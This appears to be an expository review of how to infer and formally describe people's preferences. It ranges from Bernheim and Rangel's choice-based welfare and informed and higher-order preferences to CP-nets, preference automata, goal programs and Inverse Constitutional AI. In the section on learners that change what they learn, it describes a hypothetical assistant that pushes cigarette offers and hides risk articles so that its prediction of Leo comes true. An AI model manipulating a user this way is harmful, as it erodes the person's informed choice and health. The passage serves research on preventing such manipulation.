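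The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to deal with conflicts between a person's choices. They note in *Toward Choice-Theoretic Foundations for Behavioral Welfare Economics* that standard economics assumes choices don't vary with "ancillary conditions", such as how the options are presented. Since choices do vary, in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008) they replace the usual preference relation with a stricter one. Roughly, a person unambiguously chooses x over y if she never chooses y when x is available. They show that, under weak assumptions, this relation has no cycles, and that it ranks as many options as possible without overruling any choice.

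Never overruling a choice leaves gaps in the ranking an observer can infer. Someone who refuses to sell a bet for less than $6 has in effect chosen it over $5. If she takes $5 over the same bet when offered the two directly, she has not unambiguously chosen either one over the other. An observer who follows Bernheim and Rangel will therefore not rank the two, which seems right if Slovic is right that people often construct such preferences only when asked for them.

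Leo poses the opposite problem. He never turns down a cigarette, whether he is at home, at work or in the pub. His choices are consistent, so he unambiguously chooses smoking.

Bernheim and Rangel allow for refinements, and an obvious one is to discard choices people make under distorting conditions. We could discard Ben's choice of a tin he misread, since he has made many others after reading the label correctly. But Leo has believed that smoking is harmless for as long as he has smoked. If we discard every choice that depended on this belief, we have none of his choices about smoking left. It is also difficult to decide what counts as a distortion without assumptions about what Leo is trying to achieve. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* presents the absence of such unverifiable assumptions as an advantage of the approach.

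### What Leo would prefer if he knew

If none of Leo's actual choices will do, we can ask what he would prefer with better information. A definition of informed preference might run as follows:

*Leo has an informed preference for x over y if he would prefer x to y, for himself as he actually is, once he had accurate beliefs about the facts in F and had thought about them in manner M.*

The definition leaves F and M unspecified. The philosopher Richard Brandt required that a desire survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Others have required complete information and unlimited cognitive ability. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) calls preferences that meet this extreme standard "ideal". He reserves "informed" for those that people can form from accurate information and careful judgment.

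In simple cases the blanks hardly matter, as an example with invented numbers shows. De Font-Reaulx's formula adds an outcome's intrinsic value to the value of its effects on other outcomes. Suppose Leo values the pleasure of a lifetime's smoking at 20 and an early death at −100. He thinks smoking raises his chance of an early death by one percentage point, so smoking is worth 20 − 1 = 19 to him. If the true figure is 40 points, it is worth 20 − 40 = −20, and his informed preference is not to smoke. Someone who got three times as much pleasure from smoking would have an informed preference to carry on (60 − 40 = 20), so an informed preference isn't always for the healthiest option.

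The phrase "for himself as he actually is" comes from a refinement associated with the philosopher Peter Railton. A fully informed Leo might never have started smoking, so he would have no use for nicotine gum, but he could still want the actual Leo to have some. According to Fumagalli, even leading critics of informed preferences consider the refinement an improvement.

David Sobel thinks the hope of constructing a fully informed point of view is misguided. He worries that some ways of living can be known only by living them, and that knowing one may prevent a person from knowing another. For example, someone who has nursed lung cancer patients can't also know what a cigarette is like for a person who has never worried about smoking. Connie Rosati argues that a person might not recognise the judgments of their fully informed self as authoritative. If learning everything would turn Leo into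 somebody with quite different concerns, it's unclear why Leo should care what that person wants.

Both objections affect the calculation above, which assumed that information changes Leo's beliefs but not how much he enjoys smoking. Suppose instead that the true increase in risk is 10 percentage points, and that learning the facts about lung cancer would reduce his pleasure from smoking to 5 units. With his present pleasure, smoking is worth 20 − 10 = 10. With the pleasure he would have after learning the facts, it is worth 5 − 10 = −5. The two calculations give opposite results for his informed preference, and we can't decide which to use by learning more about lungs.

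Fumagalli concedes that the usual criticisms cast doubt on both actual and ideal preferences, and he calls the ideal version untenable. But he defends informed preferences, arguing that information and consistency come in degrees and that the amount required can reasonably vary with the person and the choice. Leo only has to know roughly how dangerous smoking is, not everything that could be known about it.

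This does answer Sobel and Rosati in Leo's case, since he is still recognisably Leo after reading an accurate leaflet. But an observer still has to decide what counts as informing him, because a leaflet might leave him smoking and a visit to a cancer ward might make him stop. Critics whom Fumagalli cites say that such decisions require value judgments, and that different methods of reconstructing informed preferences give different results. A description can still be exact if it specifies the leaflet. "Leo would prefer not to smoke if he believed the published mortality figures" is a claim an observer could test by showing him the figures and seeing what he does.

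### Preferences about preferences

Information doesn't always change what people do. Suppose Leo's doctor convinces him of the risks of smoking. He now wants to stop, but he still wants to smoke, and most days he does.

Leo has become what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called an unwilling addict. In a 1971 paper, Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as a desire for a drug, from second-order desires, which are about one's own desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants that desire not to determine what he does, while a willing addict has the same craving and is happy to act on it. An observer who recorded only what the two men took would describe them the same way.

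Choices about future choices can distinguish a willing addict from an unwilling one. If Leo gives his cigarettes to a friend and asks her not to return them, he is choosing to have fewer options. If he ranked only smoking and not smoking, he would have no reason to do this, because he could keep the packet and not open it. Some economists therefore define preferences over menus of options. Leo may then prefer a menu without cigarettes to one with them, even though he would choose a cigarette from the second. Keeping the packet is weaker evidence, because he could be a willing addict or an unwilling one who overestimates his ability to resist.

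Higher-order preferences also offer a way to decide which choices are mistakes without an outside standard. In a 2015 email to Sugden, Kahneman argued that people often feel that some of their choices express their "true self" better than others. For example, many people think that they choose better when calm than when upset, and that their true self eats fewer sweets than they do. On this view, the person herself selects the conditions under which her choices count. Kahneman added that people sometimes can't do this. When they discover that they rank two medical programmes differently depending on whether the outcomes are described as lives saved or lives lost, they may be "dumbfounded", with no sense that either answer is the real one. Sugden doubts that people have such a true self, or that their opinions about it depend any less on context than their other preferences do.

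A 2022 experiment by Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck gives some evidence on this. Participants first selected rules they wanted their choices to follow, knowing that these rules might later override their choices. Then they chose between lotteries. When a choice broke a rule they had selected, they could change the choice, give up the rule, do both or do neither. They selected the standard rules of rational choice 85% of the time and the opposite rules 10% of the time, and they often changed their choices to fit the standard rules.

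Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data rule by rule. People were reliably more willing to correct violations of a standard rule than violations of its opposite for only two of the six rules. One was transitivity, and the other requires that a choice between two options not depend on whether a third is available. They confirmed the second result with 451 new participants. They found no such evidence for independence, the axiom that mixing the same chance into both options shouldn't change which one a person prefers. People may reject independence when they see what it requires, or, as Bayle and colleagues suggest, the rule may be so complicated that people don't notice when they have broken it. Either way, an observer who corrects every inconsistency in a person's choices will make some corrections that the person hasn't endorsed.

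*Learning (meta-)preferences* builds this idea into a model for AI systems, in which something in a person's decision-making counts as a bias only if the person regards it as one at some level. Higher levels take precedence over lower ones, and more than two may be necessary. For example, someone may want her choices not to depend on what else is available, yet on reflection approve of an exception for politeness, as when Sen's dinner guest leaves the last apple for others.

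However, it isn't obvious why higher-order preferences should always override lower-order ones. Suppose Miriam's family considered music frivolous, and that she wishes she didn't want the orchestra job. A machine that removed the job from her options would satisfy her second-order preference, but it might be enforcing her family's opinion more than hers. Higher-order preferences can also rest on false beliefs. Before he saw the doctor, Leo had no objection to wanting cigarettes, because he thought they were harmless. An observer who consulted his higher-order preferences would have concluded that his smoking was fine.

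### Putting a date on a preference

Leo's story now covers several stages of his life, and it helps to list what each option implies at each one.

| | At 17 | At 30 | At 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo's situation | Has never smoked and doesn't want to | Smokes daily and thinks it harmless | Knows the risks, usually smokes and wishes he didn't want to |
| Present disposition | Not smoking | Smoking | Usually smoking |
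| Unambiguous choice at that age | Not smoking | Smoking | Neither, if he sometimes refuses |
| Informed preference | Not smoking | Not smoking | Depends on whether his judgment or his behaviour decides |
| Higher-order preference | None yet | No objection to wanting cigarettes | To stop wanting them |

An observer who pooled Leo's choices from all three ages would conclude that he was erratic or not very interested in cigarettes, though neither was true at any age. A description of his preferences should therefore include a time, for instance by writing x ≻ₜ y for "at time t, he prefers x to y".

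A description of a preference often needs to record when the outcome happens as well as when the person holds the preference. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people plan to wait for a larger reward while both rewards are distant, then take the smaller one when it becomes available. Similarly, Leo may prefer on Monday not to smoke on Friday, but prefer to smoke when Friday comes. If the description records only that both preferences are about Friday, he seems to contradict himself.

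Some preferences change only because beliefs change. Leo's present preferences change when the doctor corrects his estimate of the risk, but the informed preference he had at 30 does not. Addiction, by contrast, changes how much he wants a cigarette whatever he believes. Hunger, ageing, changes of circumstance and the act of choosing can also affect what people want. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people came to value an option more after picking it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain.

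Adding dates makes the description accurate, but it doesn't settle whose preferences count when Leo at 17 and Leo at 45 disagree. One reason to favour the present Leo is that he is the one choosing. However, young people often don't want the preferences they can expect to have when they are old, and their older selves have to live with what they decided. An observer needs Leo's Friday preferences to predict what he will do on Friday, but to help him on Monday she has to decide whether to go by his Monday or his Friday preferences, and she can't settle that by observing him.

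### When the learner changes what it learns

So far the observer has only watched. An AI system that recommends, answers questions and gives advice also affects what people want, and Kanwal and Tran argue that this makes it a mistake to treat preferences as a fixed target. They write the process as:

(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P( · | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

Here x is the state of the world, θ the person's preferences, b her beliefs, a the system's action, and m the way the interaction presents information and options. The formula means that these together determine the probabilities of the next state, preferences and beliefs. In the usual approach θ has no subscript, because it never changes.

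Suppose an assistant predicts that Leo wants cigarettes, shows him offers for them and leaves out articles about their risks. He smokes more, and the prediction comes true. Testing the prediction against his behaviour would reveal nothing wrong with it, because the assistant has made Leo fit it.

Kanwal and Tran summarise earlier work by Micah Carroll and colleagues, which shows that existing methods of learning preferences implicitly favour a person's preferences at different times. Learning from demonstrations favours the preferences she had before the system affected her, training on human feedback favours her later judgments, and recommender systems favour what engages her now. Carroll and colleagues also considered a cautious rule, under which a system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences under consideration. Suppose the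 assistant could cure the 30-year-old Leo of his craving. As an ex-smoker he might be grateful, but as a contented smoker he would consider the cure a loss, so the rule forbids it. Kanwal and Tran expect that a system following this rule would often have to do nothing.

Kanwal and Tran's own proposal is to limit how a system may change people. One constraint, reflective endorsement, requires that the person not be too dissatisfied with how things went, judging by her preferences at the end. Another limits the conflict between her short-term wants, goals, identity and values. But an assistant could satisfy both by persuading the 45-year-old Leo to stop worrying and enjoy his cigarettes, which would end his inner conflict and leave him content. Kanwal and Tran recognise the danger of manipulation, and also want people's beliefs to be well grounded. In Leo's case this third requirement matters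 most, because it rules out the assistant that hides the articles. It helps less when two possible future selves would have equally accurate beliefs but different tastes.

*Learning (meta-)preferences* suggests a more direct protection, inferring preferences only from data the AI could not have influenced, such as the person's behaviour over the past year. The AI would then aim at what Leo's preferences were, and would gain nothing by changing what he prefers now. If its questions about his higher-order preferences could steer his answers, it would have to leave those answers out too. This removes the AI's influence from the evidence but not other people's, such as that of whoever told Leo that smoking was harmless.

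## Formal languages for preferences: logic, conditional networks, automata and programs

An observer who has settled which of Ben's preferences count still has to write them down. Suppose Ben is ordering from a set menu, and his dinner has ten features with two options each: fish or meat, white wine or red, coffee or no coffee, and so on. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible dinners. With n features there are 2ⁿ, so twenty features give more than a million dinners, too many for anyone to list in order of preference.

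A language lets the observer describe a ranking in far fewer sentences than there are dinners. *Preference Handling*, a tutorial for computer scientists by Brafman and Domshlak, separates the language from its interpretation, the rule that determines which rankings fit a given set of sentences. Two people can accept the same sentence about Ben but interpret it differently, and so disagree about what he will order.

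No language can describe every ranking briefly. There are so many ways to rank 1,024 dinners that identifying one ranking generally takes more than 8,700 yes-or-no answers, however well the observer chooses her questions. Choosing a language therefore means guessing what kinds of ranking people have, since only some rankings will be short to state. One guess is that each option has its own value and that these values add up. The observer then needs only 2n numbers, but she can't use them to describe tastes like Ben's for varied meals.

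### Preference logic

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright developed a formal logic for preferences in *The Logic of Preference* (1963). Its basic sentences have the form φ ≻ ψ, where φ and ψ are descriptions built with "and", "or" and "not". On his interpretation, "Miriam prefers a concert to a film" means that she prefers an evening with a concert and no film to one with a film and no concert, if the circumstances are otherwise the same.

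The phrase "otherwise the same" limits which dinners a preference statement compares. Brafman and Domshlak describe several ways to interpret a general statement such as "Ben prefers fish to meat". Under what they call the totalitarian interpretation, he prefers every fish dinner to every meat dinner, whatever comes with them. On the ten-feature menu, this statement settles 512 × 512 = 262,144 comparisons. This interpretation usually assumes too much. If Ben also prefers white wine to red in the totalitarian sense, the two statements contradict each other, because the first ranks fish with red wine above meat with white and the second ranks it below.

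Another interpretation is that he prefers a typical fish dinner to a typical meat dinner, but then someone has to define "typical". The most cautious interpretation is *ceteris paribus*, or "other things being equal". Let z stand for a full set of choices about everything except the main course. The sentence then means:

(fish, z) ≻ (meat, z) for every z

This settles only 512 comparisons, each between two dinners that differ in nothing but the main course.

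The definition is exact only if we know which features z includes. Take the sentence "Miriam prefers being vaccinated to not being vaccinated". If z includes whether she catches the flu, the comparison holds that fixed, so vaccination brings her only a sore arm and the sentence is false. If z leaves out the flu, the sentence is true. With a complete list of features, a ceteris paribus sentence expresses only what someone wants for itself.

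Sentences of this kind don't specify how strong a preference is, so they can't express how much extra Ben would pay for fish or what risk of a bad meal he would accept to get it. An observer can test such a sentence by offering Ben two dinners that differ only in the main course, but the options in ordinary choices rarely differ in just one way.

### Conditional preference networks

People's preference between white and red wine often depends on what they are eating. A conditional preference network, or CP-net, can represent such preferences. Each statement in it ranks the options for one feature, and the ranking may depend on the choices made for other features. Ben's statements about food and wine might be as follows.

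| Feature | Depends on | Ben's preference |
|---|---|---|
| Main course | Nothing | fish ≻ meat |
| Wine | Main course | With fish, white ≻ red; with meat, red ≻ white |

The network itself is a diagram with a point for each feature and an arrow from the main course to the wine. To interpret it, we read every statement ceteris paribus and then apply transitivity. Ben's three statements put all four dinners in order:

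fish with white ≻ fish with red ≻ meat with red ≻ meat with white

The middle step may surprise him. Because he prefers fish to meat other things being equal, he must prefer fish even when the wine is red, which is the wrong wine for fish and the right one for meat. If he would rather have meat with red wine, the observer has to replace "fish over meat" with "fish if the wine is white, meat if it is red".

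With that change, the food depends on the wine and the wine depends on the food. This loop is harmless because fish with white and meat with red each beat both mismatched dinners, and the network doesn't rank those two matched dinners against each other. Other loops produce contradictions. Suppose Ben wants his food to match the wine but his wine to contrast with the food. He then prefers fish with red to fish with white, meat with red to fish with red, meat with white to meat with red, and fish with white to meat with white, which makes fish with white better than itself. Brafman and Domshlak note that a network without loops never has this problem, and that a computer can quickly check for loops.

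A third feature could be coffee, which Ben prefers to no coffee. The network wouldn't rank fish with white wine and no coffee against fish with red wine and coffee, because one has the better wine and the other has the coffee. Ben may well know which he would take, but CP-nets can't express that the right wine matters more to him than the coffee. A missing ranking therefore doesn't imply that he has no preference.

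Finding the best dinner is easy if the network has no loops. The observer picks the best main course, then the best wine for it, and so on through the features. Comparing two dinners can be much harder. She has to find a chain of dinners leading from one to the other, where each step changes one feature for the better, and the chain may be very long. Depending on the network's shape, the problem ranges from solvable in polynomial time, which is manageable, to PSPACE-complete, where every known method can take exponentially long. Sorting a whole list of dinners without contradicting the network is still quick, because she can put unranked pairs in either order and never has to prove that one dinner beats another.

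To learn a network from choices, an observer has to work out which features each preference depends on, then fill in the preference for each case. If Ben chooses white wine over red with fish, the observer can fill in one case. She has to offer him the same wines with meat to find out whether his preference depends on the food.

A CP-net also has a fixed list of features. Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Change*, describe someone who prefers fish to soup and has never heard of turmeric. After eating a soup with turmeric in it, she prefers soup with turmeric to any fish. An observer then has to add a statement about turmeric to her network and withdraw "fish over soup", which used to be correct. Cadilhac and colleagues propose rules for such revisions that keep the network consistent while changing as little of it as possible.

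Their other example is a smoker who also wants a healthy life without friends nagging her. At first she simply prefers to smoke. Then she decides that the healthy life without nagging matters more, and her preference becomes conditional. She prefers not to smoke if quitting gets her that life, but to smoke if she can't have it. Months later her craving has turned into aversion, and she prefers not to smoke in either case. A CP-net can express all three stages exactly, but it doesn't explain why she moved from one to the next.

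### Preferences about the order of events

The list of features that describes Ben's dinner doesn't record whether he drinks his coffee before or after the fish. Temporal logic can express this order. Its formulas are true or false of a whole sequence of steps, and its usual operators are "next", "eventually", "always" and "until". "No coffee until fish" is true of a dinner if the fish arrives at some point and Ben has no coffee before then.

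Such formulas can be short even for tasks that no reward for single steps can express. One such task, always moving in the same direction on a grid, can be written as "always north, or always south, or always east, or always west".

A formula only divides sequences into those that satisfy it and those that don't, whereas a preference may need several levels. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rahmani and Fu, 2025) uses a preference automaton, which has a finite number of states and moves between them as events happen. Each state has a rank, and a partial order determines which ranks are better than others. To compare two sequences, we run each through the automaton and compare the ranks of the states where they end.

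In their example, a robot bee pollinates a garden for a human supervisor. She most prefers that the bee pollinate tulips first and then at least one other kind of flower, and least prefers that it pollinate nothing, only daisies, or only orchids. She can't compare the two outcomes in between: pollinating only tulips, and pollinating two kinds of flower starting with daisies or orchids. If the bee visits the tulips, the automaton moves to a state with the rank for "only tulips". If the bee then visits the daisies, the automaton moves to a state with the top rank.

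An automaton of this kind can also represent Ben's preference for varied meals, another preference that rewards for single steps cannot express. It needs a starting state, one state for a tuna lunch, one for an anchovy lunch, one for a varied day and one for a repetitive day, with the varied day ranked above the repetitive one.

Automata have a fixed amount of memory, so they can't keep a count that grows without limit. Suppose Miriam wants to visit her mother at least as often as her father over her lifetime. An automaton can track a lead of up to five visits, but it needs more states each time that limit is raised. The ranks also only order the results, so the supervisor's automaton doesn't determine how large a chance of the best result would justify risking the worst. She might care about this because the bee can't pollinate in the rain.

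Rahmani and Fu studied how to learn an automaton from comparisons. The learner shows the supervisor two sequences, and she says that one is better, that they are equally good, or that she can't compare them. Letting her say she can't compare them avoids the problem with forced choices that Benavoli and colleagues described.

The learner wants the smallest automaton that fits the answers. It is easy to build a larger one by giving every observed sequence its own state, but that automaton only lists the data and predicts nothing new. Rahmani and Fu proved that deciding whether a fitting automaton with at most k states exists is NP-complete. A proposed automaton can therefore be checked quickly, but no method can quickly find one for every sample unless P equals NP, an open question that most experts expect to be answered in the negative.

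The proof builds on an older result about ordinary automata, which only accept or reject sequences. Finding the smallest one that fits a set of accepted and rejected sequences is known to be hard. We can turn any such set into comparisons by ranking every accepted sequence above every rejected one and treating sequences within each group as equally good. A fast method for solving the preference problem would therefore also solve the older problem quickly.

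The hardness result applies to arbitrary samples. Rahmani and Fu also give an efficient algorithm that builds a tree of all the observed sequences, then merges states wherever the result stays consistent with the supervisor's answers. They prove that it recovers the smallest correct automaton if the sample is "characteristic", which roughly means that it contains enough comparisons to rule out every wrong merge. The supervisor's answers must also all be correct, which is a demanding condition because people often contradict themselves.

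### Goals as programs

Programs can count, do arithmetic and remember what has happened, so they can express nearly any preference that someone can state exactly. *Goals as reward-producing programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025) proposes that human goals are programs that take a record of what someone did and return a score for how well they achieved the goal.

To find out what goals people come up with, the researchers built a simulated child's bedroom containing balls, blocks, a bin and other objects. Online participants explored the room and invented a scored, single-player game using only what was there. A longer preprint, *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024), describes the procedure. Participants wrote down any preparation the room needed, how to play and how to score, then tried the game and could revise it. Sessions took 44 minutes on average. The researchers excluded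 games that broke the rules or were unclear, along with two that were too complicated to model, leaving 98.

They translated these by hand into a small programming language, which they extended whenever a game needed something new. A program must have gameplay conditions and a scoring rule, and may also have instructions for setting up the room and a rule for ending the game. In this language, "preferences" are the gameplay conditions, which describe patterns to look for in the play, and only the score ranks one way of playing above another.

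In one participant's game, the player throws a ball at a wall and scores a point for catching or touching it afterwards. In simplified pseudocode, the program might look like this:

```
condition wall_catch:
    for some ball b and some wall w, in this order:
        once     the player holds b
        while    b is moving and the player is not holding it,
                 b touches w at some moment
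        once     the player holds b or touches b

score:
    1 point x the number of times wall_catch happens
```

An interpreter, a program that runs other programs, searches the record of play for stretches that match the condition. A throw that bounces off the wall into the player's hands scores a point, and a throw into the bin scores nothing. The program also determines the score in cases the inventor may never have considered. If the player drops the ball and it rolls to the wall and back against her foot, she gets a point, because the condition requires only that the ball is moving and that she isn't holding it.

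The games had a lot in common. Davidson and colleagues found 126 different building blocks, such as "the player holds something", ignoring which objects were involved. The five most common made up nearly half of all uses, while 63 appeared only once. People also relied on common sense about objects. They threw balls but never tried to stack them, and they stacked blocks and occasionally threw them.

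A hand translation might miss what the inventor meant. Davidson and colleagues checked this by running each program on its inventor's own play. Of the 98 participants, 86 satisfied at least one part of their program and 56 satisfied every part. Some of the other 42 may have missed their shots or not bothered to try, since nobody paid them to play well, but the check can't distinguish these cases from bad translations.

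### Generating new games

Davidson and colleagues then built a model that invents games of its own. It needs a measure of how much a program resembles a human game, which they call fitness:

f(g) = θ · φ(g)

Here φ(g) is a list of 89 features of the game g, such as the length of its program, whether the scoring rule uses every condition, and whether any participant did what the conditions require. The weights θ determine how much each feature counts.

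To fit the weights, the researchers made 1,024 corrupted copies of each human game by deleting a random part of its program and growing a random replacement. They then chose weights that made this quantity as large as possible across the human games:

exp(f(g⁺)) / [exp(f(g⁺)) + Σₖ exp(f(gₖ⁻))]

In this formula, g⁺ is a human game and the gₖ⁻ are corrupted ones. The expression has the same form as the Luce choice rule with β = 1. The fitted weights maximize the probability that someone choosing by fitness would pick the human game from a set of 1,025 games.

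The model searches for high-fitness games by a kind of evolution. It keeps an archive with 2,000 places, each for a different type of game, such as games with one throwing condition and no preparation. At every step it takes a game from the archive and changes it at random, sometimes by swapping in part of another game. The new game enters the archive if its place is empty or holds a less fit game. The search starts from random programs and never copies a human game directly, although human games shaped the fitness measure.

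By the end of the search, half of the 2,000 games were fitter than the median human game. This shows that the search works, but not that the games seem human, because the same model both guided the search and scored the results. The researchers therefore had 100 new participants each rate nine games without knowing where they came from. Three were by people, three were "matched" games from the same places in the archive as those human games, and three were "unmatched" games of types that no participant had invented. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

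| Question | Human games | Matched games | Unmatched games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 3.94 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
| Fun to play | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.07 |
| Fun to watch | 2.39 | 2.31 | 2.02 |
| Creative | 2.32 | 2.21 | 2.14 |
| Human-like | 2.81 | 2.67 | 2.12 |

Raters did not reliably distinguish human games from matched ones on any question, including those about difficulty and how helpful the game would be for learning to use the room. In the main analysis, unmatched games were rated less understandable, less fun to play, less fun to watch and less human-like than human games. In one unmatched game, the player must throw golf balls into a bin but loses four points for each ball that lands there.

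The matched games differed substantially from the human ones. On average, only about a third of the recorded play that satisfied part of a human game or its match satisfied part of both. But the study is too small to show that people find the two equally human. It had 30 games of each kind, and raters often disagreed. When the researchers compared human and matched games of equal fitness, the human ones seemed more human-like by a margin that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). The human games also averaged only 2.81 for being human-like. The language model GPT-4 wrote all the descriptions from the programs, so raters never saw the inventors' own words. This may have made the human games sound more mechanical.

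Games with higher fitness scores seemed easier to understand, more fun and more human-like, but less creative. The researchers suspect that the fitness measure gives higher scores to the most typical games, which in this room are simple throwing games.

### From playful goals to preferences

These programs describe preferences in a narrow sense. The score in the wall game ranks ways of playing it, so a player who adopts the goal prefers five catches to four. It doesn't rank playing the game against other activities, such as having supper. Each participant invented only one game, so we can't learn from the data how one person's goals compete or fit together. The fitness measure is also the same for everyone, and describes what people in general come up with rather than what a particular person wants.

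The goals in the experiment were also ones that suit programs, because the researchers asked for games with a score and excluded those that needed too much subjective judgment. They say it isn't obvious how to write a program for a goal like doing well in school, and suggest using a range of programs instead of one. Even then, somebody has to supply the basic terms. In the bedroom these are relations such as "in", "on" and "touching", which a computer can check. But much of what people care about involves terms such as "kind" and "well educated", which a computer can't check in the same way.

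The study's strongest result is that ordinary people, asked to invent a game, produced goals that a list of utilities for objects could not describe. These goals depended on the order of events and the number of successes, and they combined several conditions. Goals outside the laboratory seem likely to be at least as complicated, though this experiment can't show it.

The researchers have since moved from writing goals down towards inferring them. In *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025), participants launched a ball into a scene with bins, conveyor belts and portals. The researchers collected 394 goals, such as landing the ball in a grey basket for ten points, with two more points for breaking a box. This time a language model drafted the translations and the researchers corrected them. Each participant also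 recorded at least six attempts at each goal.

Each attempt consists only of a power and an angle, so a computer can simulate all 36,000 possible launches and score each one under a given goal. The researchers smoothed these scores, so that a near miss gets some credit, and turned them into probabilities with softmax. Given several candidate goals, their method picks the one that makes the participant's attempts most probable. This is Bayes' rule with equal prior probabilities.

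The method did substantially better than chance with two to eight candidates, but the list of candidates always included the right answer. Someone watching a stranger has no such list and must find the goal among all the programs the language allows. The method also assumes that people are trying to score as highly as possible, but someone demonstrating a game may deliberately show what happens when a shot goes wrong.

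Other researchers use programs for related purposes. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), a language model writes many short programs that could have produced a person's observed behaviour. These programs describe what a person does, not what she wants. "At eight she walks to the fridge" may predict Miriam's mornings well, but a helper who finds the fridge empty needs to know what she was going to get. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) discusses Eureka, a system in which a language model writes reward functions from task descriptions and improves them based on how well they work. It judges the resulting functions effective but hard to interpret, which is a serious drawback if the aim is to describe preferences rather than train a robot.

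### What a richer language costs

With the ten-feature menu, the number of comparisons an observer needs grows quickly as Ben's preference about each feature depends on more of the others. If it never depends on the others, she can learn which option he prefers for every feature from ten comparisons. If his preference about each feature except one depends on one other feature, and she knows which, she needs 19. If his preference about each may depend on all the others, she needs 5,120, one for every pair of dinners that differ in a single feature. Even those comparisons might leave many dinners unranked.

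Data alone can never single out one program, because infinitely many programs always fit what the observer has seen, so she also needs a prior that makes most of them improbable. She could prefer short programs, though a program's length depends on the language. Davidson and colleagues learned something like a prior, a fitness measure, from other people's games, and it made a large difference. When they instead generated more than six million programs at random from their language's grammar, guided only by the frequencies found in the human games, just 11 passed a basic check for coherence. The fitness measure also generalized to new games. When fitted to 78 of the human games, it scored the other 20 almost exactly as highly.

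But a prior learned from other people works best for people who resemble them. Davidson and colleagues mention Gareth Wild, who set out to park in every space in a supermarket car park. An observer who describes drivers by how they trade off walking distance against effort could watch him for years and conclude only that he parks at random. A language that can express "every space" includes the right answer, but if the observer's prior comes from ordinary shoppers, she will need to see him pass up many good spaces before she considers it.

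## Descriptions in natural language, free and structured

Terms such as "kind" are hard to express in a goal program, but a language model can usually identify the kinder of two letters to a grieving friend. An observer can therefore write "Ben likes oily fish and smoky flavours" and use a language model to interpret it. The model can predict that Ben would probably enjoy smoked mackerel, which the observer could not have inferred from his ranking of other fish.

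A text about preferences can describe a person or instruct a machine. "Miriam prefers short answers" describes Miriam, and her choices can show that it is false. "Give short answers" is an instruction to an AI system, so it may be a bad one but can't be false. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 is also an instruction. Someone who writes a vague instruction can later decide what it should mean, but if a description of Miriam is vague, the observer has to find out which reading, if any, is true of her.

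### Compressing choices into principles

In constitutional AI, a training method from 2022, a language model judges answers by a written list of principles. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) works in the opposite direction, from judgments to principles. Its five-step algorithm starts with pairs of texts from which someone has picked the better one, and looks for a list of at most n principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of the picks as possible.

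1. A language model looks at one comparison at a time and proposes rules of up to ten words that might explain the pick, such as "select the more polite output". A second prompt asks for rules that favour bad answers, since one prompt rarely produced both kinds.
2. The algorithm groups similar rules together.
3. It keeps one rule from each group, chosen at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining rule to every comparison, and votes for the first text, the second text or neither.
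5. The algorithm drops rules that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10% of the comparisons. It ranks the rest by right votes minus wrong votes and keeps the top few, usually five.

To test the list, the researchers gave it to a language model and counted how often the model made the same picks as the people. Language models have already learned a lot about what most people like, so the model might match ordinary picks without help from the list. For this reason, the researchers also tested it on invented tastes (cats over dogs, green over blue, lemon ice cream over raspberry) and on human picks they had reversed.

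| Comparisons | Agreement without principles | Agreement with principles |
|---|---|---|
| Invented tastes (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 38% | 87% |
| Human picks (GPT-4o) | 73% | 68% |
| Human picks, reversed (GPT-4o) | 27% | 66% |

The reversed picks are the best evidence that a short text can carry information about preferences. The algorithm used 65 comparisons, and the table gives its agreement on 65 others, whereas the invented tastes had no separate test set. Agreement on the reversed picks fell to 41% when the researchers kept rules at random instead of testing them. On the ordinary picks, the principles made the model slightly worse, perhaps because it followed five short rules instead of its own more detailed representation of what people like.

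These human picks were majority votes among four people, so the principles describe a group. The researchers also wrote principles for two individual users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. With each user's own principles, the model matched 93% of the first user's picks, up from 83%, and 94% of the second's, up from 89%. But the users had made only 12 and nine picks, so the gains were about one pick for the first user and, on average, half a pick for the second. The researchers also tested the principles on the same picks they had used to write them. The example shows how one might describe a person this way, but it gives little evidence that the description would predict that person's next choice.

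Findeis and colleagues warn that several lists of rules may fit the same picks equally well, and that a rule can match people's picks without being their reason. In one set of Chatbot Arena data, a rule favouring the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched people's picks 57% of the time. Presumably few people wanted a lack of brevity, but they may have wanted detail, and detailed answers tend to be long.

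### What a list leaves out

Suppose the list for Ben has three principles: he prefers healthy suppers, quick suppers and cheap suppers. Baked salmon is healthier than instant noodles, but the noodles are quicker and cheaper. The list is compatible with either choice, since Ben should have the noodles if each principle counts as one vote and the salmon if health comes first.

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much the method of combining principles matters. They used six language models to infer principles from three collections of comparisons, then combined the same principles in different ways. A language model that read the whole list and decided for itself, without stating how it weighed the principles, matched 64.5% of new human choices, only slightly more than the 60.7% matched by a simple majority vote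 among the principles. The two methods agreed only 73% of the time. These figures imply that, in every 100 comparisons, the language model was right and the vote wrong about 15 times, and the reverse happened about 11 times.

The meaning of a single principle also depends on the reader. When two models both thought a principle applied, they agreed on which answer it favoured about 73% of the time. One model asked twice agreed with itself about 81% of the time, so some of the disagreement between models is noise, but some comes from different readings of the same words.

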